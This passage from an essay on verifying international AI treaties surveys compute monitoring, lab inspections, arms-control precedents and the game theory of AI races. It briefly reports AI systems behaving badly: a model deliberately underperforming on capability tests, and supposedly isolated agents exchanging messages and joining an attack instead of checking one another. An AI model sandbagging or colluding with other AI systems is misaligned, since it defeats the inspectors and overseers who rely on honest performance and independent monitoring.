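Electricity records may also not be enough to identify a data centre, because a constant load of 10 megawatts could instead come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 small sites, inspectors would have 300 false alarms to investigate.

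At a site that inspectors know about, power use shows whether the chips are running but not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could slow a training run by about 20 per cent to make the chips appear to be answering users' questions. To counter this, inspectors could read the code for a short period and record how much power the permitted work uses. They would then need to see the code again only if the pattern of power use changed. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within two years.

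### Records of training runs

A data centre could log everything its chips do, including the code and data they use and regular snapshots of each model in training. Inspectors would choose a few segments of training at random, rerun each from its starting snapshot and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. If the results match, and the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' working time, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

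Accounting for every operation is difficult. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. A member could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the other 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the strictest limit in the draft agreements, for something else.

Since the register would contain a member's most valuable code, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties check it in a data centre they both trust. The parties would first have to build one with hardware that neither side suspected the other of tampering with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running work in this way is one to five years off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later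 ask, the member must show that its declared work matches those hashes. The method does not cover data centres that the member never declared.

Researchers differ on how soon such equipment could be dependable. Harack and colleagues think network monitors might take only months of concentrated work to design and install, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both until much more research and testing has been done. Both views could be right if the first monitors arrive quickly but are easy to cheat.

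A cruder method may be more useful in the short term. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer written questions, but they couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think existing network equipment, cameras and site visits could enforce this within a year, without anyone reading the code. The method would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slower connections. Where no method gives enough confidence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

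### Staff and work logs

Employees may know about a secret project that leaves no trace in the official records. A coalition could interview them in a neutral country and offer asylum to those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart think it could set up both schemes in less than a year. The coalition could also track the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to build frontier AI or advanced chips, to notice if many of them suddenly disappeared from public work.

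According to Baker and colleagues, how well interviews and informants work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is about 92 per cent if 500 people know, but 22 per cent if only 50 do. Automating research would therefore make exposure less likely, because fewer people would need to know. Harack and colleagues would use interviews and informants alongside other methods, but would not make an agreement depend on them alone.

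Messages, code and experiment logs are probably the best evidence that a leader is withholding discoveries. A research team that uses a new method has to write it down somewhere. But the company being inspected runs the systems that store these records, and its staff can discuss sensitive matters in person or do the work at another site. An inspector may also fail to recognise an important idea in an ordinary-looking change to the code.

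### The models themselves

Inspectors can test what a finished model can do, even if the records of its training are inaccurate. But a member could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, so inspectors need to confirm that the two are the same. Secure hardware could hash the model during testing and again during use, and inspectors could check that the hashes match. Scher and Thiergart think this is one to four years away, because current chips may not withstand an attack by a state with physical access to them.

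Even when inspectors test the right model, they may miss some of its abilities. They may not know how to get its best performance, the developer may have deliberately trained it to do badly, or an advanced model might underperform deliberately. Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model designs a working cyberattack, it certainly has that ability, but inspectors can't be sure it lacks the ability just because it fails.

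A member could also hide its best model. Others might notice if its economy or armed forces then advanced in ways that would be hard to explain without better AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that the model would be much harder to notice if the member used it only for hacking or further AI research, the uses that could most help it build a decisive lead.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

Most of these methods would be unnecessary if inspectors could go in and look. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes this as "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centres. They could question employees and examine the hardware, and would have read-only access to the companies' messages, work logs, code and data on chip use.

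Many AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. AI Frontiers argues that these companies could allow inspection mainly by letting inspectors read the data they already collect. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were for permitted research. Inspectors could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work unsupervised, or on which skills a company trains its models to improve.

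AI Frontiers claims that none of this requires new technology, which seems largely right for known laboratories. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can replace technology, since inspectors who can read the code don't need a device that infers what it is doing from a chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise classes site inspections as ready for use, though it notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

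Technology that lets inspectors into a laboratory may not let them catch a state that is determined to deceive them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues with four levels of AI auditing. The highest level is meant to detect active deception, and Brundage and colleagues call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025), still lists monitoring known computers as a research question. Whole-Lab Inspection could probably expose a company that broke the rules in its normal work long before it could expose a government that kept false records.

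The inspectors would also have far more material than they could read. AI Frontiers suggests they use the company's own AI agents, or outside systems they trust, to search it for possible violations. But AI systems meant to check one another may cooperate instead. METR (August 2026) reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and joined in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hidden sites and scattered training

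To find projects outside the known laboratories, AI Frontiers proposes that chip-makers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would subtract the chips at declared sites from the recorded total, then check the result against satellite images and electricity data. This could work well for chips made after the agreement began, but it could miss the roughly one million older chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

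Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites with at least 10,000 H100s can be found if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

A cluster of AI chips hidden on the seabed would be hard to keep running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the case of 100,000 H100s in sealed underwater containers. Seawater would cool the chips, and existing cables could carry the power. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many of the faults would need someone to unplug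 or clean a part by hand.

A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but the project would be slow and expensive. Satellites might also detect the construction, and only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would be more likely to build underground or disguise the data centre as a factory.

Spreading training over many small sites is a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made training 30 per cent more expensive, they think a state that wanted to cheat could afford it.

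Having more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. That falls to 64 per cent if the chance for each site is 5 per cent, and to 18 per cent if it is 1 per cent. These chances are unlikely to be independent, though. A disguise that works at one site may work at all of them, and a single engineer who has visited all 20 could reveal the whole project.

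Whole-Lab Inspection therefore needs a nearly complete account of the world's existing chips, which AI Frontiers treats as a fairly simple addition. Compiling it requires no scientific breakthrough, but it could take a long time, and every chip that goes missing in the meantime makes the final count less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites could stop once the count is complete and inspectors follow every new chip from the factory.

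### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. If algorithmic efficiency continues to triple each year, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in a little over four. Those 1,000 chips would fit in a building that inspectors couldn't distinguish from a supermarket in satellite images.

A fixed limit on training runs would soon be out of date for the same reason. With today's methods, 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations. With methods from three years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three and a half months. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work as the previous year's for the same power. A coalition that controlled the supply of new chips could keep those gains from a cheat, but it couldn't withdraw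 algorithms that had already been published.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as one way to slow this process. Such a ban would be hard to verify, because research on algorithms can begin with small experiments. But inspectors could enforce it inside the main laboratories, which might otherwise make most of the discoveries that a hidden project would use.

How much these efficiency gains matter depends on what the members have agreed to do. If they have all stopped at a certain level of capability, the hidden project can catch up and overtake them, and each year it needs fewer chips to do so. If they are still developing AI together, they benefit from the new algorithms too, so a project with 1 per cent of their compute should stay behind them, at least while more compute continues to produce better AI. A coalition that shares technology can therefore tolerate small hidden sites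 that would be dangerous to a coalition that has halted its work.

### Counting missiles and uranium

AI Frontiers compares Whole-Lab Inspection to the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

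Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Up to 30 inspectors could live next to one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

The START treaty, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted under agreed rules. Inspectors could choose a missile and ask their hosts to open the front. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

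Missiles suited inspection because they were large, came from known factories and could not be copied. Inspectors didn't need to know what an INF missile was for, because having one after the deadline broke the treaty. AI chips resemble missiles in some of these ways, and Scher and Thiergart cite the monitoring of factory exits under START as a model for data centres. But a chip can train a forbidden model one day and serve customers the next, and the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The treaties also covered far fewer places than an AI agreement would. The INF quota of 185 visits in 13 years would not be enough to follow up the 300 false alarms in the earlier illustration.

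Argentina and Brazil are an example of rivals inspecting each other's civil technology. By the 1980s both had built uranium enrichment plants that were not under international inspection, and each was suspicious of the other. Their presidents visited some of these plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, whose Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and whose Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The inspectors make around a hundred inspections a year. The IAEA also inspects the plants, under an agreement it signed with the two countries and ABACC in December 1991.

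Each nuclear plant that ABACC inspects keeps accounts of how much uranium it receives, sends out and has in stock. Inspectors weigh and measure the material to see whether any is missing. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This gives inspectors a physical threshold that changes little over time.

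The nearest equivalent in AI is a balance of computing time, in which a data centre accounts for every hour that its chips could have worked. But an amount of computing time that was too small for a dangerous training run last year may be enough this year. An AI agency modelled on ABACC would therefore have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and its members would have to accept closer inspection each time.

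### Inspection between companies and governments

AI companies have already tried a limited form of mutual inspection. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models' own behaviour. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's models did, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better in most of the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, because of uncertainty about the answers.

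The exchange showed that direct competitors can find faults in each other's products without handing over their code. It was an easy test of the fourth premise because both companies volunteered and the models were already on sale. Neither company could learn from the exchange whether the other had a better unreleased model or was training one.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would be better placed to find out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to admitting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. The value of these pledges will depend on whether the evaluators can see unreleased models and chip use, and whether the company can dismiss them for what they report. The evaluators would also come from a third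 party, and a Chinese government that distrusted American companies might want to send its own inspectors.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, a much smaller step than mutual inspection. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. An incident channel depends on what each government decides to report, so it can't reveal a secret project. But Argentina and Brazil also began with visits that gave neither side a right to inspect, and they agreed on regular inspections a few years later.

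## What inspection gives away and why it is refused

Inspectors who can tell whether a member is breaking an agreement usually also learn other things, such as how well a site is guarded and what else goes on there. The fifth premise is that the parties will accept this exposure to get an agreement. Governments have often refused to. Rivals could keep the same balance of power more cheaply if they all agreed to arm less, yet they rarely reach such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main reason is the information inspection reveals.

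### How much access an agreement can bear

A state could always prove its good conduct by letting the other side inspect it, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman think an agreement must let the inspecting state see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would do better to break the agreement itself, by attacking or by building weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

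A simplified example shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose a state will cheat unless the other side has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Satellites and spies provide a 30 per cent chance, and each yearly inspection adds 10 percentage points, so at least three inspections are needed. Without inspections, attacking would leave the inspecting state 5 units worse off than keeping the agreement. Each inspection reveals weaknesses that reduce this loss by 1, so three or four inspections a year would deter both cheating and attack. If each inspection reduced the loss by 2, the inspecting state would gain by attacking after three inspections. No agreement would then work, because three is also the minimum needed to deter cheating.

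Better satellites could save the agreement. If they raised the chance of catching a cheat without inspections to 40 per cent, two inspections would be enough.

Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspection, the other state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Until one of them cheated, both would save the cost of an arms race. But if a state's response would have been too slow without an agreement, the agreement would not fix that.

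The model applies only if the third premise holds. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that how rivals would verify a deal matters only if they are open to one.

### What states have refused to show

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him.

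Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This assumes that American leaders mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes, rather than to remove Saddam for other reasons.

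States may also want to hide their weaknesses from friends. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces, partly because they would reveal how little it had in stock. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to defend France against a German attack. If France saw what one British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop relying on that promise. Members of a coalition could have similar reasons to keep inspectors out, even if they trusted one another's intentions.

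The same powers did agree to limit their battleships in treaties signed in 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspections.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. They then proposed inspecting a single missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987, although the Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

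The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has arisen in some of the most important races. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspection would have prevented.

### Missiles, biology and AI compute

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civil uses. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

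Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies. The table shows four of them, with AI compute added.

| Technology | Military and civil uses | Range of uses | Main agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow | SALT, then START with inspections |
| Warships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Naval treaties without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | NPT, with close inspection of civil plants |
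| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard to tell apart | Wide | Biological Weapons Convention, without standing inspections |
| AI compute | Large sites are easy to find, but their uses are hard to tell apart | Wide | No international limits yet |

Nuclear plants suit inspection despite their military importance. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to examine the plant closely. But a visit reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. This helps explain why Argentina and Brazil could open their enrichment plants to each other.

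Missiles became easier to control as they became more distinct from space rockets. In 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s, long-range missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the SALT agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since satellite photographs are more useful when the two kinds of rocket look different.

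Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in the "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian purposes are hard to tell apart. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about American satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed.

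Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the evidence of a system's purpose may be buried in its code. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places AI compute between missiles and biology. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile field, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checked what the chips were running could learn about all three.

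The evidence about AI is indirect. Only five of the technologies fell in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so their data can't show how states would treat an agreement on chips. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead of limits on having it. Other states could then watch for harmful effects without examining the systems, but they could respond only after the damage was done. Such rules would be little use against an actor whose first harmful act gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

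### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including how the inspections would work, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the tests that most needed inspectors.

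Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical calculation. Suppose that instruments left 20 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors chose which to visit at random. If one of the 20 was a secret test, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 60 and 92 per cent. Three visits might therefore be enough if only a long series of tests would matter militarily, but even seven would be too few if a single test could be decisive.

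Opponents of a ban could also point to ways of cheating that were real but difficult, such as setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. Nobody knew how practical this would be, so each side could assume whatever supported its position.

An AI agreement would raise similar questions about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Governments would have to answer these questions again each time they lowered the compute limit.

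### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no standing inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

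In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visits to one another's biological sites. Their experts visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but the governments never agreed on rules for visiting military ones, and the visits stopped. Even a thorough visit to a civil plant might have revealed little about whether it was used for weapons. Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that a plant may also contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

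Later talks on a permanent inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The nature of biotechnology made these disputes harder to resolve, but it wasn't the only cause.

Russia may have kept inspectors out of its military sites to hide illegal work, or to protect ordinary military secrets. Iraq refused access even when it had no active weapons programme. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating when an inspection would expose a lot. Suppose 20 per cent of states are cheating, and 90 per cent of cheats refuse an inspection. If 60 per cent of honest states also refuse, only 27 per cent of the states that refuse are cheating. If inspections revealed so little that only 10 per cent of honest states refused, the figure would be 69 per cent. A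 coalition can therefore learn more from a refusal if it makes inspections less intrusive.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley gives three warnings against relying on AI and better sensors to let states verify more while intruding less. The access that shows compliance also reveals secrets, better monitoring tools are also better spying tools, and governments decide politically how much verification is enough.

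If the United States and China agreed to declare large AI training runs in advance, even a summary of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its data centres are. An analyst could combine that summary with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use to work out when the next model is due. Each country could also keep the other's data and study it years later with better AI.

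Daley thinks these problems could make each other worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. The agreement's opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

In the earlier example, a better tool might destroy the agreement. Suppose that with AI analysis, each inspection adds 15 points to the chance of catching a cheat, up from 10, but inspectors also learn three times as much about other things. Two inspections now provide the 60 per cent chance that previously took three. But they reduce the inspecting state's loss from attacking by 6 instead of 3, which makes an attack worthwhile.

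AI would make agreement easier if it improved detection faster than it increased exposure. Daley doesn't measure whether it does, so his argument shows only that better monitoring could backfire. He also admits that a state expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have no reason to warn its rivals.

Daley's main remedy is to let the inspected party check what the monitoring system collects, keeps and reveals. He also wants the parties to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from several countries did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades. An AI agreement would need much faster test cycles.

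### Whether laboratories have secrets left to protect

AI Frontiers, which proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, replies that inspectors would give away little because foreign states can already steal AI companies' secrets. Staff often move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Spies can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can get in through networking software or tampered hardware. AI Frontiers argues that even a company that fixed its obvious weaknesses would find it extremely hard to keep out a determined state.

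This argument is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for military vulnerability. AI Frontiers itself suggests that if a country refused inspection, others could slow its AI development by sabotaging training runs or chip suppliers. Inspectors who had studied a data centre's software and layout would know how to sabotage it more effectively. A government that expected its rivals to use this knowledge would have the same reason as Saddam to keep inspectors out.

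A coalition that shares technology loses less by exposing trade secrets, because its members plan to share many of them anyway. But if inspectors passed on discoveries that a leader was holding back, they could undermine Stafford and Trager's bargain just as theft would, so the coalition would still need to limit what information inspectors could take home.

### Monitoring that reveals only violations

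Inspection can give away less if a machine examines the data and alerts people only when it finds a violation. The Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts if a bag contains explosives but doesn't show its handler what else is in it. An encrypted monitoring network could likewise collect data that nobody can read unless the data meets conditions the parties agreed on beforehand. Some facial-recognition systems already work on encrypted images and report only whether a suspect appears in them.

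A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can therefore be confident that the colours differ, although he never learns which ball is red.

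In the same way, a data centre's operator could prove that none of its recorded jobs broke an agreed limit without revealing what the jobs were. But the proof wouldn't show that the record was complete. The chapter calls this kind of difficulty the "oracle problem". An automated system can check only the data it receives, so a member that tampers with the sensors can make it produce a false result.

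Even yes-or-no answers can give away a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. Suppose a member has up to a million chips and inspectors can ask whether the number is above any figure they choose. By halving the range each time, they could narrow it to fewer than 1,000 possible values after ten answers and find the exact number after 20. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance as well as hide the underlying data.

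The closest precedent in the chapter is ThinThread, a prototype surveillance system that William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency (NSA). It would have kept each person's data encrypted unless a judge found good reason to link that person to a serious crime. The NSA cancelled it and eventually used a system without these protections. The chapter strongly favours encrypted monitoring, and a prototype that never went into full use can't show how well the protections would have worked. But the case suggests that an agency able to build a system with privacy protections may still prefer one that lets it see more.

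Encrypted monitoring also makes abuse harder to notice. Members can see when one of them uses force against another, but they may not notice someone secretly copying data from the monitoring system. The Foresight Institute chapter suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might show that the system had collected only what the rules allowed. The proofs couldn't rule out a hidden camera in the room or a second copy of the data, so members would still need to examine the equipment.

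The INF sensor only had to recognise a type of missile. An AI monitor might have to determine whether an experiment was forbidden research, which is harder to define and takes much more information to identify. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that such methods could protect a whole agreement against a hostile state. Encrypted monitoring looks most promising for simple questions, such as whether a job exceeded a compute limit.

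### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States should not seek an agreement at all. Missiles can be counted, but one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. Since China is behind in advanced models and chips, they argue, slowing everyone down would help it catch up. (A footnote says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains the argument about counting, and that Dodge and Hochberg edited it.)

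Their point about unequal compliance is serious. In an open country, employees, journalists and courts may expose a violation that an authoritarian government could keep quiet. But this also gives the more open side a reason to want inspection. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. Washington would probably learn more about China from inspections than Beijing would learn about the United States.

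Counting chips can limit how much computing power a member could use in secret, though Dodge and Hochberg are right that it can't show what a model is for. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms-control treaties. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, partly because long-term access would have exposed too much. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile. An AI agreement that ended its inspections to protect secrets could run into the same problem.

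Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China and its allies advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise. They concede that current controls have gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Closing these gaps would require much of the chip and customer tracking that an inspection agreement would, but without China's cooperation.

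Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. If an intelligence explosion came within that time, denying China chips might matter more than any treaty. If it didn't, China could eventually build comparable systems with its own chips, and the United States would have no inspectors there and less to offer China for letting them in.

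## Whether a member that cheats can be stopped in time

Detecting a cheater protects the other members only if they can stop it before its lead becomes decisive. They will have to stop cheaters less often if members have little to gain by cheating, so the sixth premise depends on incentives as well as speed.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. So both defect, although both would have been better off cooperating. There is more hope of cooperation in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if he expects the other to join him.

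*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The table compares the payoffs in the paper's example with typical payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races and the other holds back | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
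| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than one in nine, so even fairly weak inspection could provide enough reassurance. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone achieves nothing, because a state gains by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back.

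Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, other nuclear powers have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They are responding to people who want the United States to race for that advantage. They add that a system able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government, even in a democracy.

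The one-in-nine threshold depends on illustrative numbers, in which a state that holds back alone does only slightly worse than one in a race. If holding back alone instead meant losing its independence, scored at −20, the state would need to be at least 72 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, holding back also requires a lot of trust. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. Inspection would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent for the United States to hold back. If it also feared war and a coup, and so put the total danger of racing at 40 per cent, it would prefer to hold back even without inspection.

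### Beliefs that turn one game into the other

A formula from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, shows which beliefs matter. They give a value of 1 to keeping an agreement, and 0 to losing a race or suffering a catastrophe. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

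*W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1.

The table shows how likely a cheater must be to win before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe | 33% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 30% |

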